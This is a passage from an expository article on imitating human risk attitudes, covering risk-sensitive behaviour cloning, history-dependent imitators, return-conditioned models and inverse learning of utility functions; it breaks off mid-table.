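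Their method doesn't replace RS-BC, however. Its policies depend only on the current state, so it would treat the two wallets alike. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues also choose the risk measure themselves rather than basing it on the demonstrator's attitude to risk. They usually use CVaR at level 0.05, and they keep the measure fixed throughout training.

### Totals the demonstrator never reached

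A clone trained on wallets of 0 and 1,000 euros has no examples for a wallet of 400, so RS-BC chooses *safe* or *risky* with equal probability. This choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, which covers only the task in the recordings. In that task, neither the demonstrator nor a perfect imitator ever has 400 euros. An imperfect imitator, however, may make a mistake, reach a total the demonstrator never had, and act at random from then on.

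The imitator can fail at rare totals even within the original task. If the demonstrator suffers a large loss in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recordings contain no example of it. The imitator will then respond to such a loss at random. This adds little to the Wasserstein distance, because the loss is so rare, but it could greatly change the CVaR at a low level. How someone responds to a rare large loss may also be the most important part of their risk attitude.

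An imitator with no examples for a total has more sensible defaults than acting at random. It could use the demonstrator's average behaviour in the same state, as an ordinary clone does, or copy what the demonstrator did at the nearest total. A neural network with the total as an input would generalise to unseen totals in some other way. The theorems don't cover these options, and Lazzati and Metelli leave large and continuous tasks to future work. Copying from the nearest total can be far off. In the wallet game, a person with square-root utility switches to gambling at 6.25 euros, while an imitator using this rule would switch at 500.

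### The same returns from different behaviour

Suppose a coin toss sends a driver down one of two roads, and each road offers the same slow and fast options with the same rewards and risks. The driver goes slowly on the road past a school and fast on the other. An imitator that does the reverse has the same return distribution, so RS-KT can't distinguish it from the driver. RS-BC can distinguish them because it copies the driver's actions in each state, and the two roads are different states.

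With unlimited recordings, RS-BC takes each action as often as the demonstrator does for every combination of state, step and rounded total. Summing over the totals shows that it also matches the demonstrator's ordinary occupancy measure, however coarse the grid. It therefore achieves the correct mean return under every reward function, which is the main advantage of a Markov clone. RS-KT guarantees a match only for the reward it was given. If that reward leaves out the danger to schoolchildren, RS-KT may match the demonstrator's returns perfectly and still drive fast past the school.

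Even RS-BC matches full sequences of actions only if the demonstrator responds to nothing in the past except the accumulated reward. In the example with 100 euros, it would lose the link between how someone won the money and what they did next. When that link matters, the imitator can use a different summary of the past. Lazzati and Metelli show that the same counting method works for any summary that the imitator can update from one step to the next. For the operator who cares about the highest water level, it would count actions at each running maximum. For a gambler who starts afresh after settling up, it would use a total that returns to zero at each settlement. In either case, someone has to choose the summary first, and the imitator then reproduces the joint probabilities of states and summaries.

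## Why not give the imitator the whole history?

The counting method of the previous section works only if someone has written down the reward and chosen a suitable summary of the past. An imitator that receives everything in the recording up to the present needs neither. Its policy has the form

$$\pi_h(a\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},a_{h-1},s_h).$$

An imitator that matches the demonstrator's actions after every history also matches the demonstrator's return distribution, whatever the reward function is. In the wallet game, it would learn to play safe after one side of the coin and gamble after the other, without being told that the two sides were worth 0 and 1,000 euros.

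### Robots with a memory

In robotics, memory has clearly helped imitators of humans. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared cloning from the current observation alone with cloning by a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. For most tasks, one experienced operator supplied 200 demonstrations and six operators of varying skill supplied another 300. The table gives the percentage success rates in simulation.

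| Task | Operators | Current observation | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a bin | one | 95 | 100 |
| Move a can to a bin | six | 86 | 100 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | one | 79 | 84 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | six | 53 | 78 |
| Hand over a hammer with two arms | one | 17 | 71 |
| Hand over a hammer with two arms | six | 11 | 65 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | one | 29 | 19 |

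The last task is an exception only when the imitator receives the exact positions of the objects. When it received camera images instead, memory raised its success rate from 20% to 67%. In the first two tasks, memory helped more when the recordings came from six operators than when they came from one. This is probably because earlier actions show which operator's style to continue, information that a Markov clone trained on pooled recordings lacks. But nobody wins or loses money in these tasks, so the results don't show that a recurrent network learns reactions to gains and losses.

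An imitator can also use the history to infer things that the demonstrator knew but the recording left out. For someone who maximises CVaR, that could be the threshold they set at the start. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The demonstrator knows which one, while the imitator sees only unreliable feedback after each pull. An imitator that interpreted its history properly eventually matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

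### More histories than recordings

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, without further assumptions, copying a history-dependent demonstrator can take an impossible amount of data. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, even

$$(S-1)^{H-1}-1$$

recordings can be too few. The bound behind their result on total variation, in the previous section, is this one.

For a concrete case, suppose a person watches 20 fair coin tosses and then chooses between *safe* and *risky*. There are three states (the start, heads and tails) and 21 steps, so the formula gives $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ recordings. There are $2^{20}$ equally likely sequences of tosses, and the person may have a separate rule for each one. Any given sequence is missing from that many recordings with a probability of

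$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{20}}\right)^{2^{20}-1}\approx\frac1e\approx 0.37.$$

After a missing sequence the imitator can only guess, because the person's choices after other sequences don't help predict the choice after this one. Half of these guesses are wrong, which makes the imitator wrong in about 18% of all episodes. The proof averages over all possible demonstrators of this kind, so every learning algorithm does this badly with at least one of them.

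With 1,000 recordings, the imitator has seen at most 0.1% of the sequences and has to guess in the other 99.9% of episodes. Suppose each head pays 1 euro and the person responds only to the total. There are just 21 possible totals, so an imitator that counts choices at each total would have to guess in only about 0.1% of episodes.

### Simple rules for long histories

A person with a million unrelated rules is not a realistic demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the data requirement depends on how many policies the imitator has to choose between, and they allow states of any kind, so a whole history can count as a state. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, and suppose the demonstrator never randomises. The imitator picks the policy that makes $n$ recordings most probable. Combining two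 of their results, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chance that it departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode is at most

$$\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

For the 20 coin tosses, the next table shows how many recordings guarantee a chance of at most 4%, with 95% confidence.

| What the choice may depend on | Possible rules | Sufficient recordings |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | 145 million |
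| The number of heads | $2^{21}$ | 3,500 |
| Whether the number of heads reaches some minimum | 22 | 1,200 |

The imitator in the last row could still receive the exact sequence as input. It needs little data because its candidate rules are simple. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar result for policies that depend on a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the weights are the same at every step, the error shrinks roughly like $d/n$, however long the episode is. Recurrent networks and transformers also reuse their parameters at every step. This reuse may explain how Mandlekar's networks learned from 200 demonstrations, although the theorem doesn't cover every aspect of training a neural network.

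Adding up rewards is a simple rule too, so a network could learn to track accumulated reward by itself. But the guarantee requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates and that the imitator see what the demonstrator saw. With few recordings, a network may also learn a different rule that fits them equally well.

### Repeating instead of responding

People often do the same thing many times in a row, so their last action is a good predictor of the next. Suppose someone gambles whenever their balance is above a certain level, and the balance crosses that level once in every 50 choices. An imitator that repeats the previous action matches 98% of the recorded choices without using the balance at all. But when it acts by itself, the previous action is its own, so once it gambles it keeps gambling even if the balance falls below that level.

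Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, describe this as a well-studied failure called the copycat problem (Wen and colleagues, 2020) or causal confusion (de Haan and colleagues, 2019). Swamy and colleagues report that developers of driving systems had encountered it with steering, braking and acceleration.

The problem is worse when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't. Suppose each day has ten rounds, and each round offers a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 100 euros or nothing. The gamble wins 80% of the time on good days and 20% on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The demonstrator knows which kind of day it is, so they always gamble on good days and never on bad ones. The recordings don't show which kind of day it was. The table gives average totals in euros.

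| | Good days | Bad days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 800 | 500 | 650 |
| Markov clone | 650 | 350 | 500 |
| Clone with full history | 800 or 500 | 200 or 500 | 500 |

The clone with full history makes its first choice at random and then repeats it nine times, because everyone in the recordings who gambled once kept gambling. On a quarter of all days it gambles through an average of eight losses, which an observer would probably take for loss chasing. On another quarter it turns down an excellent bet ten times in a row and looks timid, although the demonstrator is neither timid nor prone to chasing losses.

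On new recordings of the demonstrator, this clone predicts 95% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for the Markov clone. The usual check therefore strongly favours this clone, even though it earns no more than the Markov clone and its results vary far more.

Swamy and colleagues explain the mistake with Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the hidden fact, here the kind of day, and let $o_i$ be the result of action $a_i$. When the demonstrator has chosen the actions, the right way to infer $c$ is

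$$p(c\mid \text{history})\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i\mid c)\;P(o_i\mid c,a_i),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Their choice to gamble is good evidence of a good day. But an imitator's own random choice is no evidence of anything, so it should leave out the factor $\pi^E$ and learn only from the results. After gambling once and losing, it should put the chance of a good day at 20%. Cloning keeps the factor and puts it at 100%.

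Showing the clone its accumulated reward doesn't remove this problem. After the first round, a total of zero can come only from a lost gamble, so a clone that sees that total also gambles again. The theorem behind RS-BC doesn't apply here because the odds depend on something outside the state.

In the game with five levers, ordinary cloning sometimes kept pulling the first lever it had tried and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 pulls. A slight change in how reliable the feedback was could turn success into failure. Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a speed that only the demonstrator knew. Giving the imitator the last five steps made cloning worse on average, but it did not do the same to DAgger, a method in which the imitator acts and the demonstrator then labels the situations it reached with the right actions. On the gambling days, if we asked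 a demonstrator after the clone's first lost gamble, the answer would be "stop" four times out of five.

DAgger needs a demonstrator who is willing to answer questions, and people may answer differently when the money isn't theirs. An easier precaution is to test a finished imitator on invented histories. If its choice changes when we change only the earlier actions, but not when we change only the winnings, it is probably copying a habit.

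### Long memories in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Torne and colleagues proposed past-token prediction as a remedy for robots. They train the network to predict earlier actions as well as future ones, so it has to keep track of what it has done. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested their own version on a real two-armed robot, in tasks that require memory. Their table of success rates, in percent, also includes a method that keeps only a few important past images, or keyframes.

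| Task | Current image | Full history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Replace a mug | 0 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5 | 21 | 52 | 56 |

When given the full history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the recordings covering too few of the possible histories. Their number grows exponentially with length, and a robot that makes a small mistake soon has a history unlike any in the recordings.

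An experiment with a simulated robot that had to type a seven-digit password supports this. The network needed to remember how many digits it had already typed, and telling it that number during training improved its count on new human demonstrations. But on the robot's own attempts, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A network can thus learn to work out a running total from a demonstrator's history and still get it wrong from its own. This is a good reason to calculate accumulated reward outside the network whenever the reward is known.

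Keyframes, like accumulated reward, work because they reduce many different histories to the same short input. A separate vision-language model picks the keyframes using a description that someone has written for each task, so the designer still has to decide what matters. With enough demonstrations of the mug task, the full history did as well as keyframes.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about simply lengthening the history. They trained almost 200 policies and found that a better network design and more data prevented many of the failures that others had reported. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to the side it came from. Even though this task requires memory, policies with a long history did worse than those with a short one when trained on half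 the usual amount of data, but better when trained on the usual amount. They failed mostly because they pushed badly, and rarely because they forgot the side.

Training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories also helped when data were scarce. The reason past-token prediction works is less clear. Torne's version first trains the image-processing part of the network on short histories, then freezes it. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing helped in most of their tasks, but Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it did substantial harm.

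A policy may also rely on history it doesn't need. In *WorldToken* (2026), 50 robot policies trained on ten steps of history succeeded 28% of the time on average when they were given a single step, while policies trained on a single step succeeded 47% of the time. So if an imitator of a person's risk attitude uses past winnings, that is weak evidence that the person used them.

### Asking for a return

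Some sequence models receive a number that looks like accumulated reward but runs in the opposite direction. The best known is Decision Transformer, from 2021. At each step of a recording, its input includes the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end, along with recent states and actions. To use the model, someone requests a total $G^*$. After accumulated reward $g_h$, the return-to-go is

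$$\hat R_h=G^*-g_h.$$

For a fixed request, the return-to-go contains the same information as $g_h$. During training, however, it is calculated from rewards that come later. In recordings of the person with the wallet, the return-to-go at *offer* is always 50 when the person chooses *safe* and 0 or 150 when they choose *risky*. The network can therefore predict every choice without using the amount in the wallet, because the return-to-go reveals the result of a gamble the person had yet to make.

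A user might then request 1,150 euros, the person's best result. With 1,000 in the wallet, the return-to-go is 150 and the model gambles, as the person would. With an empty wallet, the return-to-go is 1,150, a value that never occurs at *offer* in the recordings, so the model's choice is arbitrary. If the user requests 1,050 instead, the model plays safe with 1,000 in the wallet, which the person never does. No single request reliably reproduces the person's behaviour, because the first toss decides most of the total. Accumulated reward is 0 or 1,000 both in the recordings and in use, so a clone that receives it has training examples of both values.

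The remaining distance to a CVaR threshold is updated by subtracting each reward received, just like the target return in a return-conditioned model. But an agent that minimises its shortfall below the threshold considers every outcome that might follow an action, whereas a return-conditioned model repeats actions that preceded a given return, including those that led to it by luck. When asked for 150 euros, it gambles and gets nothing half of the time. Conditioning on return can be useful for steering a model towards higher returns, but accumulated reward is the better input for copying someone's risk attitude.

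### Language models trained on human choices

Language models can read a transcript of someone's earlier choices and winnings, so they could in principle learn how people react to both. Researchers made Centaur (2025) by further training a language model on transcripts of psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, discusses Centaur's results on the two-step task, in which people make pairs of choices and learn from experience which ones are rewarded. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.51, so it typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 60%. When it played the task by itself, it also reproduced the human mixture of planning ahead and repeating choices that had been rewarded. The critique objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for such planning.

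This is some evidence that a language model can reproduce how people react to past rewards. But in the two-step task, people learn from those rewards which options are good, which is different from becoming bolder after a win when the odds are already known.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) got its best predictions from a version of GPT-4o trained on such choices, but predicting a choice between lotteries doesn't require knowing how earlier winnings affect it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which includes a risky-choice task, compares predictions from complete transcripts with predictions made after removing the instructions or masking the content. A comparison like this could help show whether a model uses past outcomes or mostly continues a pattern of choices.

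None of these results shows whether language models reproduce the house money effect, the effect of settling up, or the way people abandon their plans. One could test this by having a model play the four die rolls that Merkle and colleagues used, settling up after the third in half of the runs, and comparing its fourth stakes with people's. The model would have to choose all four stakes itself, because if it only predicted a person's fourth stake from their first three, it could score well by repeating the third.

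## Can a person's utility function be inferred from what they did?

A clone has little information about what to do when the prizes or the odds change, but a utility function might carry over to the new task. If someone maximises the expected square root of their winnings, that function determines what they would choose with a wallet of 400 euros, or for a prize of 500, even if no recording covers either case. Lazzati and Metelli also mention using the function to assess how much the person would value some other way of behaving.

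### Fitting a memoryless model to the two wallets

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a Markov demonstrator. Suppose we apply it to the person who plays safe with an empty wallet and gambles with 1,000 euros. The recordings contain a single state, *offer*, in which the person gambles half of the time. An early formulation by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) assumes that every action the demonstrator takes is optimal, which would imply that the person is indifferent between playing safe and gambling.

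Other models allow for mistakes. A common one assumes that people choose an action of value $Q$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. An even split between two options then means either that their values are equal or that $\beta$ is zero and the person chooses at random. If the model also assumes that the person cares only about the mean payoff, the gamble is worth 75 euros and the safe option 50, so $\beta$ must be zero.

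Adding an attitude to risk to the model doesn't help if the model still omits how much money is in the person's wallet. An exponential utility with a rate of about 0.0096 makes the sure 50 euros exactly as good as the toss, so it fits the even split perfectly. If the safe payment rises to 60 euros, the fitted utility implies that the person will always take it, but someone with square-root utility and 1,000 euros would still gamble, because the toss is worth 73.69 euros to them. If the payment instead falls to 40 euros, the fitted utility implies that the person will always gamble, but with an empty wallet they would take the payment, because the toss is then worth only 37.50 euros to them.

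### The utilities that fit

In Lazzati and Metelli's utility learning problem, the reward is known and the demonstrator maximises the expected utility of the return, so their choices may depend on the reward accumulated so far. An episode has $H$ steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The utility $U$ must be continuous and strictly increasing, with $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$. These two values only fix the scale and offset of $U$, because stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change the demonstrator's choices.

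Let $J^\pi(U)$ be the expected utility of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^E$ be the demonstrator's policy. A utility function is compatible with the demonstrations if

$$J^{\pi^E}(U)=\max_\pi J^\pi(U).$$

Equivalently, each of the demonstrator's actions must be optimal in every combination of state, step and accumulated reward that they reach.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person chooses between two actions in a two-step task:

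| Return | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The person takes the first action, although its mean is 1.35 and the other's is 1.4. Compared with the second action, the first moves a probability of 0.1 from 1.5 up to 2, and a probability of 0.2 from 1.5 down to 1. The choice is therefore optimal exactly when

$$U(2)-U(1.5)\;\ge\;2\,\big[U(1.5)-U(1)\big].$$

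This rules out a linear utility, but many others remain possible. One has $U(1)=1.6$ and $U(1.5)=1.7$, another has $U(1)=0.1$ and $U(1.5)=0.6$, and both have $U(2)=2$. These two lead to different choices between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 1 under either function, so a person with the first would take the sure 1 and a person with the second would gamble.

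The wallet game gives two conditions:

$$U(50)\ge\tfrac12\,U(150) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,\big[U(1000)+U(1150)\big]\ge U(1050).$$

The choice with 400 euros depends on the utilities of 400, 450 and 550 euros, which neither condition involves. Square-root utility meets both conditions and favours the gamble. A utility that is exponential with rate 0.01 up to 900 euros and linear above that also meets both, but it favours playing safe.

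Assuming a family of functions settles the matter. If $U(g)=g^p$ for some positive power $p$, the first condition requires $p$ to be at most 0.63. Anyone with such a utility function starts gambling by the time they have 50 euros, so they also gamble when they have 400. This prediction depends on the choice of family as much as on the recordings.

### How compatible utilities can disagree

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can undermine each of their intended uses, starting with prediction. Suppose a person prefers an equal chance of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an equal chance of 0.25 and 0.75. The compatible utilities are those with $U(1)\ge U(0.25)+U(0.75)$. If $U(0.25)=0.01$ and $U(1)=1.99$, then $U(0.75)$ could be, for example, 0.02 or 0.99. Now suppose the second option is replaced by a 30% chance of 1, which has an expected utility of 0.597. The first option has an expected utility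 of 0.505 if $U(0.75)=0.02$ and 0.7475 if $U(0.75)=0.99$, so the two utilities lead to opposite predictions. The same can happen if the odds stay fixed and the rewards change.

Imitation can fail even in the original task. Suppose a person takes a sure 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. A utility with $U(0.5)=0.1$ and $U(1)=0.1/0.09\approx1.11$ is compatible with this choice but makes the two options equally good, so an imitator that optimises it might take the gamble. If the person's true utility is 1.099 for 0.5 and 1.1 for 1, the gamble loses 91% of the best expected utility. The imitator can resolve exact ties by doing what the person did, since the person's policy is optimal under every compatible utility. It can still choose badly when it optimises imperfectly and two options are nearly tied. Lazzati and Metelli note that an imitator can also clone the person's policy without inferring a utility.

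A person's choices constrain their utility function least when it is used only to compare guaranteed outcomes. If a person can have 0, 1 or 2 for certain and takes 2, every increasing utility function is compatible with that choice. If we set $U(0)=0$ and $U(2)=2$, $U(1)$ could be anything between 0 and 2.

The utilities in these proofs jump in ways few people's would, so the proofs don't show how common such disagreements are. Lazzati and Metelli's five-step task provides some evidence. For three of the 15 people who stated their choices in it, a concave, a linear and a convex utility each came within about 1% of making the person's policy optimal.

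### More tasks, fewer utilities

Demonstrations in several tasks narrow the set, because a utility must be compatible with all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that someone who saw every optimal policy of the demonstrator in every possible task could determine $U$ exactly. The proof uses the standard gamble, an established way of measuring utility. The person chooses between a sure middle return and a gamble that pays a high return with probability $q$ and a low one otherwise. At the $q$ where both options are optimal,

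$$U(\text{middle})=q\,U(\text{high})+(1-q)\,U(\text{low}).$$

If a gamble could pay either $H$ or 0, this equation would give every other utility directly. No action in the model has those two outcomes, because a return of $H$ requires the full reward at the first step, before chance separates the two branches. The proof therefore starts with three overlapping gambles. For $H=2$, they give

$$\begin{aligned}U(1.5)&=2q_1+(1-q_1)\,U(1),\\ U(1)&=q_2\,U(1.5)+(1-q_2)\,U(0.5),\\ U(0.5)&=q_3\,U(1).\end{aligned}$$

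A person with $U(g)=\sqrt{2g}$ is indifferent at $q_1=0.543$, $q_2=0.566$ and $q_3=0.707$. Solving the equations gives $U(1)=1.41$, the correct value. Once $U(1)$ is known, one more gamble is enough to find the utility of any other return.

The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and a demonstrator who reveals every tie. An experimenter could instead halve the range of $q$ with each question, and ten consistent answers would locate the tie to within 0.001. Few people are that consistent, though, and answers about single gambles may not describe how someone plays a longer game. In the five-step task, a square-root utility fitted participants' choices better on average than their own utilities, measured by standard gambles. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply such a utility over several steps, but add that the square root may happen to suit this task and do worse elsewhere.

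### Testing and finding utilities

Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, checks whether a given utility is compatible with recordings from one or more tasks:

1. Add up the rewards in each recording to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution, and calculate its expected utility.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities by sampling every action in every state, and plan with accumulated reward in the state to find the highest expected utility possible.
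3. Subtract the first number from the second, add up these shortfalls over all the tasks, and accept the utility if the total is at most a tolerance $\Delta$.

In the wallet game, the person's policy is optimal under square-root utility, so the shortfall is zero. Under linear utility, the best policy is worth 575 and the person's policy is worth 562.50, so the shortfall is 12.50.

With $N$ tasks, testing a single utility takes on the order of

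$$\frac{N^2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac N\delta$$

recordings per task, ignoring further logarithmic factors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, CATY-UL then correctly classifies a utility whose true total shortfall is below $\Delta-\epsilon$ or above $\Delta+\epsilon$. To cover any number of utilities with the same data, the requirement grows to the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$, where $L$ limits the slope of the utilities. The guarantee doesn't cover the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero.

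Nobody plays perfectly, so it makes sense to allow a tolerance, but this also admits utilities that are nearly flat over the amounts a person can end with. In the wallet game, each step can pay up to 1,000 euros, so the scale runs to 2,000, but nobody can end with more than 1,150. If a utility stays close to zero up to 1,150 and rises only after that, the shortfall from the best expected utility is tiny whatever the person does. Lazzati and Metelli divided their participants' shortfall by the best expected utility, which prevents this but favours concave functions.

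The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a compatible utility. It starts from a guess $U_0$ and repeatedly updates it:

$$U_{t+1}=\Pi\Big[U_t-\kappa\sum_i\big(\eta_i^{U_t}-\eta_i^E\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta_i^E$ gives the probability of each return in the demonstrator's recordings of task $i$, and $\eta_i^{U_t}$ gives the same for a policy that is optimal under the current guess, $U_t$. The update lowers the utility of returns that this policy produces too often and raises the utility of those it produces too rarely. The step size is $\kappa$, and $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest function that never decreases, has the required end points and is nowhere steeper than $L$. The algorithm outputs the average of all its guesses.

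In the wallet game, we can start from a linear guess, with a 50-euro grid and a step size of 50. The optimal policy under this guess is to gamble every time, which ends with 0 a quarter of the time and 150 another quarter, whereas the person ends with 50 half of the time. The update therefore raises $U(50)$ from 50 to 75 and lowers $U(150)$ from 150 to 137.50. It also lowers $U(0)$, which $\Pi$ resets to zero. The sure 50 now has a higher expected utility than the toss, 75 against 68.75, and the utility is unchanged around 1,000 euros, where the person gambles. One step has produced a compatible utility, though its bumps at 50 and 150 reflect the totals that this game produces.

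Lazzati and Metelli prove that TRACTOR-UL gets within $\epsilon$ of full compatibility after on the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ steps. For one task with five steps per episode, $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 625 million steps, ignoring constants. In practice they ran 70. On one participant's answers, a step size of 100 worked best of the six they tried, because $\Pi$ almost erased smaller changes. One of the utilities they extracted was flat between 1,000 and 3,000 euros, as though the participant placed no value on the extra 2,000.

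They also simulated demonstrators with an S-shaped utility and some noise, in tasks with up to 1,000 states. The number of steps needed grew with the number of tasks combined but not with their size, although larger tasks took longer to plan. These tests measured how well the extracted utilities fitted the demonstrations, but not whether they matched the true utility or predicted choices in a new task.

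### Demonstrators who ignore the past

Earlier methods for inferring risk attitudes mostly assume that the demonstrator considers only future outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends work that Majumdar and colleagues published the same year. It assumes that the demonstrator minimises a coherent risk measure of future costs. Every such measure is the highest expected cost over some set of distorted probability distributions. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. Learning someone's attitude to risk means learning their set, so nobody has to choose a formula for the risk measure in advance.

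Singh and colleagues prefer this to expected utility partly because the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under expected utility, modest caution about moderate sums implies absurd caution about large ones. For example, if someone with exponential utility turns down an even chance of losing 100 euros or winning 110, their rate must be at least 0.00091. They must then also turn down any even bet that could lose them 763 euros, however large the prize. Someone who judges bets by their CVaR at level 0.9 would also turn down the small bet, but would accept an even chance of losing 1,000 euros or winning 2,000.

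Coherent measures can also represent caution about unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No utility function of money explains this. If the demonstrator didn't know the odds, utility learning would wrongly attribute some of their caution to the curvature of $U$.

However, when a person evaluates the future afresh, past gains and losses cancel under every coherent risk measure, as they do under CVaR. No set of distorted probabilities can therefore explain someone whose choices depend on how much money they already have. The main experiment didn't test for this dependence. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they dared. From about a minute of each person's driving, the method reproduced styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. It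 predicted people's driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from prospect theory but also leave out the past. Their demonstrator compares what an action brings, including the value of the next state, with what they expected from it. Positive surprises count as gains and negative ones as losses, so a gain is never measured from the start of the game. The value $z$ of an action satisfies

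$$\mathbb{E}[v(Y-z)]=0,$$

where $Y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $v$ weighs gains and losses. Suppose losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains and $v$ is otherwise linear. For the toss in the wallet game, the equation becomes $150-z=\lambda z$, and with $\lambda=2$ the toss is worth exactly 50 euros. The even split at *offer* would therefore lead us to conclude that the person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. That is a believable number, but it explains neither of the person's two choices.

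Ratliff and Mazumdar fit the parameters of $v$ by choosing the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They tested this on simulated agents that crossed a grid with good and bad squares. With 1,000 recordings per agent and a smoothed version of the prospect-theory function, the average total variation distance between the fitted policy's action probabilities and the agent's was only 0.010 to 0.013. They set the reference point to zero and left estimating it to future work. For a person who reacts to past winnings, the reference point is the most important unknown.

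Wu and colleagues instead fix the risk measure and infer a random reward. They look for a reward distribution under which, as far as possible, the demonstrator's returns are at least as good as the learner's at every quantile. In one test, an agent in a small grid chose between a goal with a reliable reward and one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. It picked the reliable goal in nine out of ten recordings. The method identified both goals and the uncertainty of the second goal's reward, while an existing Bayesian method missed the uncertainty.

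This success depends on assuming that the agent is risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent would show the same preference if the second goal had a lower reward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recover a unique reward, and list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work. In simulated control tasks with rare penalties, their imitators did well with only ten recordings. One running robot scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for ordinary cloning. The demonstrators were trained to optimise CVaR, the same risk measure that the method assumes by default.

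### Asking people to compare episodes

People can also compare recordings instead of providing them. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), a learning agent plays an episode, and a person says whether they prefer it to a fixed reference episode. They are more likely to prefer it the more its total reward exceeds that of the reference. Under the usual logistic formula, if the totals differ by 1, the person prefers the episode with the higher reward 73% of the time. The agent estimates the reward from these answers and maximises CVaR.

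Unlike the policies in the previous three methods, this agent's policy depends on the remaining distance to the CVaR threshold as well as the state. The agent never observes a reward, so it updates that distance with its own reward estimates. It can therefore keep the memory a planner needs without a specified reward, but that memory is only as accurate as the estimates.

Ni and Lai take the risk level $\alpha$ as given, and one couldn't infer it from comparisons of this kind. The person compares the two episodes after both are over, when their outcomes are no longer uncertain. To learn the person's attitude to risk, one would have to ask about options whose outcomes are still uncertain, as in the standard gamble.

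Their main concern is that an adversary might reverse some of the answers. This is worse for CVaR than for the mean, because an error about an episode in the worst fraction $\alpha$ can count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much. Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about features of the task that it knows little about, where one false answer would do the most harm. With $K$ episodes, $d$ features and at most $C$ reversed answers, the total loss compared with the best policy grows like

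$$d\sqrt{K/\alpha}+dC/\alpha,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, smaller terms and a constant for how informative the answers are.

They tested the algorithm on a two-step task with simulated answers, 6,000 episodes, $\alpha=0.2$ and 20 reversals. Its average total loss ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, about half the 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all answers equally. A third version, which treated every answer as correct, sometimes had a lower loss, but with enough reversals its range of possible rewards excluded the true one.

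### When the reward is unknown too

Lazzati and Metelli consider the most interesting case to be learning both the reward and the utility, but leave it to future work. Singh and colleagues infer costs and a risk measure together, but for a demonstrator who ignores the past. When the utility is applied to the total reward, learning both functions is difficult because the curvature can be in either the reward or the utility.

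Suppose someone receives $x_1$ euros at the first step and $x_2$ at the second. One possibility is that each payment has a reward of $\sqrt{x}$ and the person maximises the mean of $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$. This person has a curved reward and a linear utility. Another is that the reward is the money itself and the person maximises the mean of $\sqrt{x_1+x_2}$. If an episode has only one payment, the two formulas are identical, and no number of recordings can separate them. With two payments, they lead to different choices:

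| Choice | Curved reward | Curved utility |
|---|---|---|
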